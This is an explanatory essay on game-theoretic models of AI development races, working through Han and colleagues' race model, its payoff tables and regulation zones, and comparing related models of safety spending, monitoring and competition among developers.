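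Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) varied how steeply the risk rises with a group's shortfall in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*. Their players sit on a grid, belong to overlapping groups of five, and copy neighbours who earn more. Each player contributes either a fixed share of an endowment or nothing. If a group needs T contributors but has only S, its members lose what they have left with probability tanh[(T − S)h]. This probability rises from zero towards one as the shortfall grows, and h sets how fast. A large h gives nearly the all-or-nothing risk of the standard game.

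With moderate targets, a larger h produced more cooperation, partly because a small h keeps the risk low even for groups that contribute nothing. Varying h therefore changes the size of the risk as well as its shape.

The result reversed when the target was so high that all five members had to contribute. When contributing cost one fifth of the endowment, an intermediate h of 0.8 led everyone to cooperate, while an h of 10 led almost everyone to defect. With h at 10, a group with four contributors is almost certain to lose everything, just like a group with none, so the fourth contributor gains nothing by paying. With h at 0.8, a fourth contributor cuts the risk from 83 to 38 percent and a fifth removes it, and both reductions are worth the cost to the member who contributes. With h at 0.1, four contributors leave a risk of only 5 percent, and the fifth member would rather take that risk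 than contribute.

A gradual risk can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether each further contribution reduces the danger enough to be worthwhile for the person who makes it. If AI safety requires nearly every developer to comply, partial compliance will be hard to sustain unless it already makes the complying developers noticeably safer.

### Paying to find out the risk

Players may also be unsure how likely a disaster is if they miss the target. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) varies this risk from game to game, with every value between 0 and 100 percent equally likely. Groups of six, picked from a population of 60, need three contributors to meet the target, and contributing costs a tenth of the endowment. Some players always contribute, some never do, and adaptive players pay a fee to learn the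 risk and contribute only if it is at least as high as their tolerance level.

Adaptive players spread best when the fee was low and their tolerance was about 50 percent, but for most combinations of fee and tolerance they took over less often than they would have by chance. The fee has to be low because the information saves little. An adaptive player with a tolerance of 50 percent skips half of her contributions, which saves her on average a twentieth of the endowment compared with someone who always contributes. A fee above that wipes out the saving, even before counting the disasters her skipped contributions might have prevented.

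Compared with a population of only unconditional players, adaptive players increased cooperation when their tolerance was low, at 20 percent for instance, and reduced it when their tolerance was 60 or 80 percent. Making information more expensive lowered cooperation when tolerance was below one half, because it drove out players who usually contributed. It raised cooperation when tolerance was above one half, because it drove out players who usually didn't.

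The tolerance that spreads most easily is also higher than is best for the players. If everyone in a group contributes, each keeps 90 percent of the endowment. If nobody does, each keeps at least 90 percent on average only when the risk is 10 percent or less. A group whose members all followed the same rule would therefore do best with a tolerance of 10 percent. Even then, free and perfect information would raise their average payoff only from 90 to 90.5 percent of the endowment, because contributing is nearly always the right choice at these costs.

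A developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards only above a certain danger threshold behaves much like an adaptive player. Cheaper tests would then lead to more safety only if developers set that threshold low enough. Zhou and colleagues also assume that paying the fee reveals the exact risk. If a test missed some of the danger, even a cautious developer would skip safeguards it would otherwise have chosen.

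## Why does the AI race model call for safety rules when supremacy is near?

Han and colleagues built their race model around the conflict between working safely and keeping up with a careless rival. The model has two developers, two moves and seven parameters. It predicts that when a large prize is within reach, developers will neglect safety across a wide range of risk levels, even though they would all earn more at those levels by being careful.

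### The rules of the race

In each round, safe development costs c and moves the developer one step forward. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves it s steps forward, where s is greater than 1. Supremacy is W steps away, so a safe developer needs W rounds to reach it and an unsafe one needs W/s. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, the safe developer needs 100 rounds and the unsafe one about 67. The first developer to arrive wins the prize B, and two that arrive together split it.

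When the finish is random, W is the average number of rounds a safe developer needs. A 1 percent chance of finishing after each round gives an average of 100 rounds, and a 1.5 percent chance gives 67. Luck affects how long the race lasts but not who wins, because an unsafe developer always beats one that is always safe.

Developers also sell products during the race. The market is worth b per round, and the developers divide it in proportion to their speed. If b is 4, two safe developers get 2 each before paying for safety. If one becomes unsafe, it gets 2.40 and the other gets 1.60.

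Unsafe development carries two risks. In each round, customers discover it with probability p_fo and refuse to use the product. The developer then earns nothing from the market in that round, and its rival gets all of b unless customers catch the rival too. The more serious risk is a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned, including the prize. The probability of a setback is p_r for a developer that is always unsafe and half that for one that is unsafe in half of the rounds. This risk applies to the race as a whole, so a developer that is always unsafe faces the same risk in a race of ten rounds as in a race of a thousand.

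In the model, a setback harms only the developer that took the risk. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) justifies this assumption by arguing that, in a race to lead one field of AI, the risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the rival suffers too, and their results for short races did not change.

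The table gives each developer's market income in one round, minus the cost of safety. The last column uses b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and a detection probability of one half.

| Developer's choice | Market income per round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | b/2 − c | 1.0 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) | 1.2 |
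| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 | 1.5 |

Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's choice in the previous round. Developers race in pairs within a population of 100, and strategies with higher payoffs spread by imitation.

### One race in numbers

Suppose the prize is 10,000, supremacy is 100 steps away, and an unsafe developer has a 60 percent chance of a setback. Each developer's score is its average payoff per round. Two safe developers each receive half the prize after 100 rounds, or 50 per round, and market income raises this to 51.

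Two unsafe developers also receive half the prize each, but after 67 rounds. That is 75 per round, or 76.5 with market income. Each has only a 40 percent chance of keeping it, so the expected payoff is 30.6 per round.

A lone unsafe developer wins the whole prize in 67 rounds. It earns 151.2 per round including market income, but the risk of a setback cuts this to about 60.5. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) states for the same model that the safe rival gets no part of the prize, so the rival earns only its market income of 1.8.

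| Expected payoff per round | against a safe rival | against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Always unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe development gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both choose it and get 30.6 each instead of 51. A rule that made both develop safely would raise their payoffs by two thirds.

The rule has to bind both developers, because one that switches to safe development alone cuts its own payoff from 30.6 to 1.8 and doubles its rival's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which AI companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. When one company holds back, its rivals at best partly match its slowdown, and the industry ends up much less safe than it would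 be under a common rule.

Exposing unsafe conduct does almost nothing to deter it when supremacy is near. If customers caught the lone unsafe developer in every round, its payoff would fall only from 60.5 to 60, because it would lose its product sales but still win the prize. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a developer caught once lost its market income for many rounds. This made no difference in short races for the same reason. A penalty can deter unsafe development only if it affects the prize or the speed that wins it.

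### Where the boundaries lie

Han and colleagues call a race "early" when the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than the market benefit b. In the example it is 100 against 4, so market income hardly matters and can drop out of the calculation. Two safe developers then earn B/2W each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r) × sB/2W. Safe development is better for the pair when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which choice spreads by imitation, Han and colleagues apply the risk-dominance test, which adds up what each strategy earns against both kinds of rival. A safe developer earns half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. It therefore collects three halves where the safe developer collects one, and it collects them s times as fast. Safe development spreads only if the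 chance of surviving without a setback, 1 − p_r, is small enough to cancel both advantages:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

When s is 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Including the example's market income lowers the upper one to 0.77. The boundaries divide the range of risks into three zones, and the next table shows one risk from each.

| Zone | Range of p_r | Risk in the example | Both safe | Both unsafe | What spreads |
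|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 0.33 | 0.1 | 51 | 68.9 | Unsafe development |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.6 | 51 | 30.6 | Unsafe development |
| Compliance | above 0.78 | 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | Safe development |

The model calls for a safety rule in the dilemma zone, the only zone where developers end up with the worse of the two outcomes. In the compliance zone, the danger to their own earnings already makes developers careful, so a rule is unnecessary. In the innovation zone, a rule would lower each developer's earnings by about 18 per round when the risk is 10 percent. Han and colleagues therefore warn against imposing regulation at every level of risk, though their warning concerns only the developers' own earnings.

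Race length does not appear in either boundary. A race must be short enough for the prize to outweigh product sales, but within that range it doesn't matter whether supremacy is 50 or 100 rounds away. Doubling the prize would have the same effect as halving the distance. The model therefore doesn't imply that the case for a rule gets steadily stronger as supremacy approaches.

### How firm are the zones?

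The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers split the same 10,000 as two safe ones, and they earn more per round only because they finish in 67 rounds instead of 100. Measuring payoffs this way makes sense if the winners can go straight on to another race that is worth as much. Over a single race, two safe developers make 5,100 each, and two unsafe ones each make 5,100 times their chance of avoiding a setback. If developers compared these totals instead, safe development would be better for the pair at any risk above zero.

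Gan's assumptions are close to that second case. In his model, a month's delay reduces the value of a company's prize by only 0.25 percent. Cutting corners to shorten a race from 18 months to 12 would therefore add about 1.5 percent to that value, and would benefit developers as a group only if the risk were below about 1.5 percent. The case for leaving developers alone in a short race depends on how much they gain when they all finish sooner, and Han and colleagues assume this gain is large.

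The dilemma zone depends on what happens to the prize after a setback. In the race model, nobody gets it. That is plausible if the setback comes after the winner has established its dominance, but if it comes earlier, a surviving rival could still win. If a survivor always inherited the prize, then at a risk of 60 percent, and ignoring market income, two safe developers would expect to earn 50 each and two unsafe ones 48 each. If a safe developer raced an unsafe one, both would expect 60. For s = 1.5, the boundaries would move to about 0.58 and 0.59, which leaves almost no dilemma zone. Safe developers would have much less to fear from a reckless rival, because they would often inherit the prize when it failed.

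Within the dilemma zone, how long a rule has to last depends on the risk, p_r. A developer with a safe rival gains by turning unsafe only if p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 when s is 1.5. Below that level, the developers would return to unsafe development as soon as enforcement stopped. Between 0.67 and 0.78, neither would gain by turning unsafe alone. At a risk of 70 percent, a lone unsafe developer earns about 45, while staying safe would earn it 51. Imitation still favours unsafe development at that risk, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses nearly everything. But two developers that trusted each other to follow the rule would have no reason to abandon it.

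A rule could also be useful in the compliance zone if the industry starts out unsafe. At a risk of 90 percent, a lone safe developer among unsafe ones earns 1.8 while the others earn 7.7, so they have little reason to copy it. Safe development pays better only once about 15 of the 100 developers have adopted it. With β, the strength of selection, at 0.1, the fixation formula used by Han and colleagues gives a safe newcomer about one chance in a thousand of taking over the population. Safe development wins in the long run because it is almost impossible to dislodge once it has taken over, but it may fail about a thousand times first. An industry with a handful of companies is unlikely to see that many attempts before the race ends. Han and colleagues also accept that encouraging safety may help in this zone, but their reason is that developers who are still exploring may not reliably copy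 the best strategy.

### Why conditional safety fails in a short race

Conditional strategies often sustain cooperation in repeated games because a player who cheats loses the other's cooperation in later rounds. In the race model, that loss comes too late to deter cheating. Suppose a conditionally safe developer meets one that is always unsafe. In the first round, the conditionally safe developer moves one step while its rival moves one and a half. From the second round on, it drops safety too and both move at the same speed, so the rival stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize.

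At a risk of 60 percent, the unsafe rival earns 60.6 per round in this race, slightly more than it would earn against a developer that never retaliated. The rival gains because customers now sometimes catch the conditionally safe developer acting unsafely, which leaves the rival the whole market. The conditionally safe developer earns 1.5, compared with 1.8 if it had stayed safe. Copying the rival neither helps it win the prize nor punishes the rival, so adding this strategy to the population leaves both boundaries where they were.

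Han and colleagues give this developer too high a payoff. The developer is unsafe in every round but the first, yet their formula leaves out its risk of a setback. Applying their own rule for that risk would lower the payoff from 1.5 to about 0.6. The omission makes no difference when the prize alone determines the result, but it makes conditional safety look better than it should in longer races, where market income matters more.

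Extra rounds helped in the climate game because players could test each other's good faith with small payments. In a short race, a developer loses the prize if it takes safety precautions for even one round while its rival does not, so it cannot test its rival's good faith without risking the whole prize.

That result holds only if the smallest lead decides the race. In Gan's model, a head start only improves a company's odds. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08 in the baseline, so one month raises its chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50 to about 52 percent. A company that could respond to a breach within a month would lose very little by having trusted its rival.

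Fudenberg and Koh show that this kind of restraint can hold. In their model, a firm's profits rise gradually with its own capability and fall with its rival's, so a small lead brings only a small gain. If one firm gets ahead, the other races until it catches up, and the leader decides how far to go expecting this response. Both firms can then prefer to hold back when the risk of disaster is high enough, though this is partly because a disaster in the model ruins them both. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

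Whether conditional safety can work among real developers therefore depends on how quickly they can detect and respond to each other's moves, and on how much a short lead is worth. The race model assumes that a developer learns its rival's choice after one round, which favours restraint. It also assumes that a lead of half a step wins everything, which discourages restraint more than early detection encourages it.

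### More than two developers

Han and colleagues extend the race to N developers. If all are safe, they split the prize N ways. If any are unsafe, the unsafe ones finish first and split it among themselves. A conditionally safe developer now stays safe only if everyone in the group was safe in the previous round.

The risk-dominance test treats every possible number of unsafe rivals as equally likely. A safe developer wins something only when all the others are safe too, and then its share is 1/N. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize if it is the only one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. Its shares add up to H_N = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, and it collects them s times as fast. Safe development therefore spreads only when

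p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

For two developers, H_N is 1.5, and the formula gives the earlier boundary of 1 − 1/(3s). For five, H_N is about 2.28. The boundaries below are for s = 1.5.

| Developers | Everyone gains from safety above | No one gains by breaking ranks above | Safe development spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
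| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Adding competitors doesn't change when safety is better for the group, but it makes safety much harder to sustain. Developers have more to gain from being unsafe, because a lone unsafe developer takes everyone's share. In the worked example, a developer with one safe rival raises its payoff from 51 to 60.5 by becoming unsafe. With four safe rivals, it raises its payoff from about 20 to 60. A larger group is also more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to make everyone else's restraint worthless. In the model, five developers need a safety rule at every risk between 33 and 94 percent.

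Other models also link more competitors to more danger, though not always for the same reason. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In their model, when the number of firms exceeds a threshold, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. When the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

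In Gan's baseline, each company devotes 11 percent of its computing power to capability research when there are two companies, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the model's maximum, when there are four. The baseline assumes that adding a company doesn't change the industry's total risk at a given pace. If each company instead adds its own fixed risk, each may slow down as more join, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

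In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, play races of three to five developers with the market rule of Han and colleagues. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed from one language model to another. This is weak evidence against the formula, partly because the prize was small. It was 100 in a race that lasted nine rounds on average, or about 11 per round, against a market benefit of 4. The evidence is also weak because some of the language models could state the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs.

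### Speed without cutting corners

All developers in the race model are equally fast until one of them speeds up by skipping safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise states that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. That may well be true of two otherwise identical companies, but real developers also differ in staff, money and computing power.

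An earlier model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), included such differences. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to go faster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team's score depends on its capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and on its safety precautions, which slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, so a careful team can still come first if it is capable enough. *Racing to the precipice* reports that extra teams can make disaster more likely in this model too, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

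The same idea is easy to add to Han and colleagues' race model. Suppose one developer has enough extra computing power to move 1.6 steps a round while working safely. A rival that skips safety work moves 1.5 steps and still loses, so it would risk a setback with no chance at the prize. The leader can work safely and still win. If the leader moves only 1.2 steps a round, the rival can overtake it by skipping safety work, and the leader may feel forced to do the same. The dilemma is therefore mostly a problem for close races, and a company with a secure lead has less excuse for neglecting safety than the two-developer table suggests.

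Developers can also speed up without cutting their safety budgets. In Gan's baseline, each company uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety, 50 percent for capability research and the rest for serving customers, so it can accelerate by shifting computing power from customers to research. Slowing down is less effective than it sounds, because computing power keeps growing and a slower company does more of its research with better equipment. Halving the research share to 25 percent delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22.

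In Han and colleagues' race model, safe developers are also slow, so a rule that requires more safety work also limits speed. Gan models the two separately. When he requires every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the companies raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which offsets part of the benefit.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on how many firms there are.

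Some safety measures may not slow a developer down, which would leave it no competitive reason to skip them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that safer designs can reduce performance but notes that some improve both safety and performance. For instance, AI models that write out their reasoning before answering perform better and are easier for people to oversee.

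The race model handles small speed differences badly, though. If skipping safety work makes a developer even slightly faster, it wins the whole prize, and with s just above 1 the dilemma zone stretches from almost zero risk to about 67 percent. If s is exactly 1, an unsafe developer only ties with a safe one and gains almost nothing from the risks it takes, so the dilemma almost disappears. Real competition is unlikely to change so abruptly. A company that delays a release by a few days for testing probably loses some customers, but the delay rarely decides who dominates a field.

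Cutting corners may also slow a developer down later. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out. They mention that repeated unsafe conduct, once detected, or a loss of public trust in AI could lengthen the race. For example, an unsafe developer that works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but loses a third of its rounds to accidents and investigations finishes no sooner.

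## Why does the same model say compliance can hurt when supremacy is far off?

When supremacy is far off, developers earn almost all their income from product sales rather than the prize, so safety work is mostly an expense. Han and colleagues conclude that in a long race with low or moderate risk, developers can end up more careful than is good for them, and that policy should then encourage risk-taking. Members of the team later wrote in The Conversation that regulating "AI marathons" in their simulations looked like stifling over-regulation. Their formulas support a narrower conclusion, partly because one formula leaves out a risk.

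### Earnings in a long race

This example has the same two developers as before, with a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5, but supremacy is now 1,000,000 steps away. The prize of 10,000 is then worth only 0.01 per round, which is small enough to ignore. Customers also catch unsafe conduct in 10 percent of rounds instead of half.

Two safe developers each sell 2 per round and spend 1 on safety, so they earn 1. Two unsafe developers each sell 1.98 on average. If customers catch only one of them, the other takes the whole market, so the pair loses sales only in the 1 percent of rounds when customers catch both. They spend nothing on safety but keep their earnings only if they avoid a setback, which gives each of them (1 − p_r) × 1.98. Safe development is therefore better for the pair when p_r is above 0.49. The general condition is

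p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)).

The boundary does not depend on speed, because two equally fast developers split the market equally at any speed. When customers rarely catch unsafe developers, the boundary is close to 2c/b, the share of its sales that a safe developer spends on safety. In the example, this is one half.

In a long race, developers earn more from unsafe development because they save the cost of safety. They gain almost nothing from speed, although Han and colleagues describe the unsafe outcome as speedy innovation. The model keeps the market at a fixed size. If faster progress made the market grow, unsafe development would look better than it does here.

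The next table gives each strategy's expected payoff per round at a 40 percent risk of a setback, using Han and colleagues' formulas.

| Expected payoff per round | against always safe | against always unsafe | against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Always unsafe | 1.30 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Conditionally safe | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

Two unsafe developers earn 1.19 each and two safe ones earn 1, so at this risk the pair does better without safety work. Whether they drop it depends on which safe strategy they use. Unsafe development risk-dominates unconditional safety, with payoffs that sum to 2.48 against 1.84, but conditional safety risk-dominates unsafe development, by 2.98 to 2.38. Conditional safety does so at any risk above 0.25, while unconditional safety needs a risk above 0.56.

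Between 0.25 and 0.49, conditionally safe developers tend to take over even though everyone would earn more by being unsafe. This is the long-race version of the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues want to make developers less cautious here, whereas developers in the short-race dilemma zone needed a rule to make them safer.

### Where the two boundaries cross

Han and colleagues simplify their formulas only for very short and very long races. Their general formulas also cover the races in between. With the example's values, and ignoring the first round, all-safe development pays better when

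p_r > 1 − (B/2W + 1)/(sB/2W + 1.98),

and conditional safety beats unsafe development when

p_r > 1 − (B/2W + 2.98)/(3sB/2W + 3.96).

The boundaries below are a calculation from these formulas and not results that Han and colleagues report.

| Race length W | Prize per round | All-safe pays better above | Conditional safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
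| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Safety is better for the group above one level of risk, and developers sustain it on their own above another. As the race gets longer, the first threshold rises slightly and the second falls much more, and they cross at about 9,300 rounds and a risk of about 0.45. When the risk lies between the thresholds, a shorter race needs a safety rule because developers would take risks that are bad for the group. A longer race needs encouragement of risk-taking because developers would be safer than is best for the group. Near the crossing point, the gap is so narrow that developers need no push in either direction.

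The point where the boundaries cross depends on the size of the prize compared with sales along the way, so 9,300 rounds doesn't correspond to a particular number of years. The boundaries cross when the prize is worth about 27 percent of what customers would spend over W rounds, and a prize ten times as large would move the crossing to about 93,000 rounds. In the race of 1,000,000 rounds, the prize is only a quarter of 1 percent of what customers would spend, so small that it hardly counts as supremacy.

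### The setback that conditional developers escape

The weak point in this argument is the payoff of 1.98 that a conditionally safe developer earns against an unsafe one. The formula for that payoff omits the conditionally safe developer's risk of a setback, though leaving it out made no real difference in a short race.

Adding the risk, which is nearly the full 40 percent, cuts the payoff from 1.98 to 1.19. Conditional safety's payoffs then sum to 2.19, which is less than the 2.38 for unsafe development, so unsafe development spreads. It is also what pays the developers best, so there is nothing for a policy to correct. In general, conditional safety now spreads only when

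p_r > 1 − (B/2W + 1)/(3sB/2W + 1.98).

This condition is the same as the one for all-safe development to have the higher payoff, except that it has 3s in place of s. The boundary for conditional safety is therefore always the higher of the two. It is about 0.78, 0.65 and 0.50 for races of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 rounds. As the race gets longer, the need for a safety rule fades away, but no need to encourage risk arises. Han and colleagues get the same long-race boundary in a variant where a disaster also ruins the rival.

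The omission may have been deliberate. In the version of the race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with volunteers, only a player who wins or ties for first place can suffer a setback. A conditionally safe developer always finishes just behind an unsafe rival, so that rule would exempt it. The exemption could make sense if the danger came from the powerful system that wins the race, but it makes much less sense when developers earn nearly all their money from ordinary products over many thousands of rounds. Two companies that sell equally unsafe products for decades should face similar risks, even if one is slightly behind.

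### How monitoring makes developers too careful

The case for encouraging risk doesn't depend entirely on the missing term. Developers that are always safe never face a setback in the model, so the correction doesn't affect them. If customers catch unsafe conduct often enough, these developers can also spread even when they would earn more by being unsafe.

Suppose customers catch it in half of all rounds and the risk of a setback is 20 percent.

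| Expected payoff per round | against a safe rival | against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Always unsafe | 0.96 | 1.20 |

Each developer earns more by developing safely, whatever its rival does, so both choose safety and earn 1 each, although they would earn 1.20 each if both were unsafe. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which developing safely is the equivalent of defecting.

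Compliance can hurt because detection costs a single unsafe developer more than it costs the pair. When customers catch an unsafe developer, its safe rival picks up the lost sales, so the pair's total sales don't fall. If both are unsafe, the pair loses sales only when customers catch both at once. Each developer therefore has a strong reason to avoid being caught, even though detection costs the two together little.

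The table shows how the boundaries move with the detection probability in a very long race.

| Detection probability | Sales of each of two unsafe developers | All-safe pays better above | Always-safe conduct spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 1.82 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.33 | any risk |
| 70% | 1.02 | 0.02 | any risk |

When the probability of detection is below about 18 percent, always-safe developers have the same problem as in a short race. Unsafe conduct spreads at some levels of setback risk where everyone would be better off being safe. Above 18 percent, always-safe developers are too careful at some levels of risk. This excess caution disappears at about 71 percent, because two unsafe developers would lose so many sales that they would do better being safe even with no risk of a setback.

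Han and colleagues find that less monitoring raises developers' average payoff when the risk is low or moderate. At a 20 percent risk, cutting the detection probability from one half to zero lets unsafe development take over and raises each developer's payoff from 1 to 1.60. Developers gain partly because they no longer pay for safety and partly because they no longer lose sales when customers catch both of them developing unsafely.

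At high risk, an intermediate level of monitoring is best. With no monitoring and a 60 percent risk, unsafe developers displace those that are always safe, and everyone earns 0.80 instead of 1. A detection probability of 10 percent is enough to reverse this. More monitoring doesn't help developers that are already safe, since customers have no unsafe behavior to detect, but it reduces the sales of those still acting unsafely, including conditionally safe developers responding to an unsafe rival. This is probably why very heavy monitoring does slightly worse than moderate monitoring, although Han and colleagues don't state the reason.

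These results assume that customers who catch a developer being unsafe return in the next round. If a developer caught once instead loses its sales for much of a long race, Han and colleagues find that the effect is the same as if customers caught unsafe conduct every time. Two unsafe developers would then earn nothing, and developers would earn more by being safe at every level of risk. The argument for less caution therefore holds only if customers often notice unsafe conduct but quickly forgive it.

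*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, which Han and colleagues wrote with Theodor Cimpeanu, uses the same race model without conditional strategies, and its long races can still become too cautious. The study places developers on networks in which a few, called hubs, compete with many others. In one long-race case, customers catch unsafe conduct 60 percent of the time and the risk of a setback is 10 percent, so two unsafe developers would earn about 1.15 each and two safe ones would earn 1 each. Keeping just one of the 1,000 developers permanently safe, the largest hub, was usually enough to make the whole population safe.

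Without such a developer, these uneven networks made unsafe conduct more common in long races than when everyone competed with everyone else. Developers therefore needed little encouragement to take risks. But some also stayed unsafe at risk levels where safety would have brought a higher payoff.

### How much is at stake

Developers lose much less per round by being too careful in a long race than by being too careless in a short one. At a 60 percent risk in the short race, each developer loses about 20 per round by ending up unsafe, or 40 percent of what it could have earned. At a 40 percent risk in the long race, each loses 0.19 per round by ending up safe, or 16 percent. But the total loss is far larger in the long race, because it lasts thousands of times longer.

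The loss also depends on how much safety costs. In the example, it costs a safe developer half its sales. If it cost a tenth instead, two safe developers would earn 1.80 each, and they would earn more by developing unsafely only if the risk were below 9 percent. At a twentieth, the boundary would be 4 percent. At these lower costs, encouraging developers to take risks would gain little, even if Han and colleagues are right about what spreads.

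More competitors strengthen the case against safety in a long race, whereas in a short race they left the better outcome unchanged. With N developers, all-safe development pays better when

p_r > 1 − (b − Nc)/((1 − p_fo)b).

For a market of 6, a safety cost of 1 and a detection probability of 10 percent, the boundary is 0.26 with two developers, 0.44 with three and 0.81 with five. (The version for N developers assumes that customers catch either all the unsafe developers or none, so its results for two developers differ slightly from those of the two-developer version.) The boundary rises because each developer pays the full cost of safety out of a smaller share of the same market, so five developers together spend 5 of the market's 6 on safety.

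In practice, some of that spending would be duplicated. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that companies could share safety benchmarks and evaluation platforms and search for flaws in their systems together. If five developers could split the safety cost of 1 that a single developer would bear, the boundary would fall from 0.81 to 0.07.

Another problem is that the total risk of a setback in the model, p_r, doesn't depend on the length of the race. Comparing a short race with a long one at the same p_r therefore assumes that unsafe work is far less dangerous per round in the long one. Suppose instead that an unsafe round is equally dangerous in races of any length, and that the total risk is 10 percent in a race of 100 steps, which an unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds. The total risk would be 65 percent in a race of 1,000 steps and almost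 100 percent in one of 10,000. Lengthening the race would then move developers out of the innovation zone and into the range where safety gives a higher payoff.

A company in a long race may also survive a setback without losing all its earnings, which would make unsafe work less harmful to it than the model assumes. But the two changes don't simply cancel, because if a company lost only its recent earnings in an accident, the risk over a short period would matter more than the risk over the whole race, and the model doesn't include such a period.

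Han and colleagues also assume that a developer that always works safely never has a disaster. If safe developers faced a 10 percent risk of disaster, the boundary above which safety has the higher payoff would rise from 0.49 to 0.55 in the basic example. Accidents that happen despite precautions therefore weaken the case for compliance, because developers bear the burden of precautions that only partly protect them.

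### Harm to people outside the industry

All these comparisons count only what developers earn. In the basic long-race example at a 40 percent risk, unsafe development adds 0.19 per round to each developer's expected earnings. If the public also lost L per round for each developer struck by a disaster, the expected public loss per developer would be 0.4 × L per round, which would cancel the gain if L were about 0.47. A developer loses 1.98 per round when disaster strikes, so there would be a net gain only if the public lost less than a quarter as much as the developer.

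The rarer disasters are, the larger the public loss must be to cancel the gain. At a 25 percent risk, it would have to reach about 1.94, roughly as much as the developer loses. At 10 percent, it would have to reach 7.82, or four times as much. Compliance could still be wasteful for a product whose failures mostly hurt its maker, but this is hard to believe of systems whose failures could disrupt hospitals or power grids, where losses to others might be hundreds of times the developer's own.

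Han and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster may harm other developers or society as a whole, and they report that their results hold when setbacks are collective. But their collective setback extends only to the rival in the race, so it doesn't answer the objection. Harm to the rival doesn't change the welfare comparison, because it affects only what a safe developer earns against an unsafe one. Public harm would change the comparison by lowering the value of the all-unsafe outcome.

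The welfare measure also leaves out customers, who appear in the model only as people who refuse a product when they learn that it is unsafe. When Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring, part of the gain comes from sales to customers who would have refused to buy had they known the product was unsafe. A regulator acting for the public would have to consider what those customers lose.

Less monitoring might not help developers if customers became suspicious of the whole industry. The race model assumes a market of fixed size, but at a 40 percent risk, a fall of about 16 percent in total sales would cancel what developers gain by being unsafe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models both users and AI companies, and media coverage damages the reputation of unsafe companies. Coverage could lead companies to make safe products and users to adopt them, if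 it was reliable and neither coverage nor safety cost too much. Information about unsafe conduct can therefore create demand, which it cannot do in a market of fixed size.

Much of the field has the same gap. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises existing models of AI development and regulation for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting users, institutions and social pressure. The models also leave out benefits to people outside the race. The article in The Conversation says heavy regulation could delay better cancer diagnosis and climate modelling. If safety rules held up such advances for years, the public might lose more from the delay than it gained from fewer accidents, but a model without users can't show whether it would.

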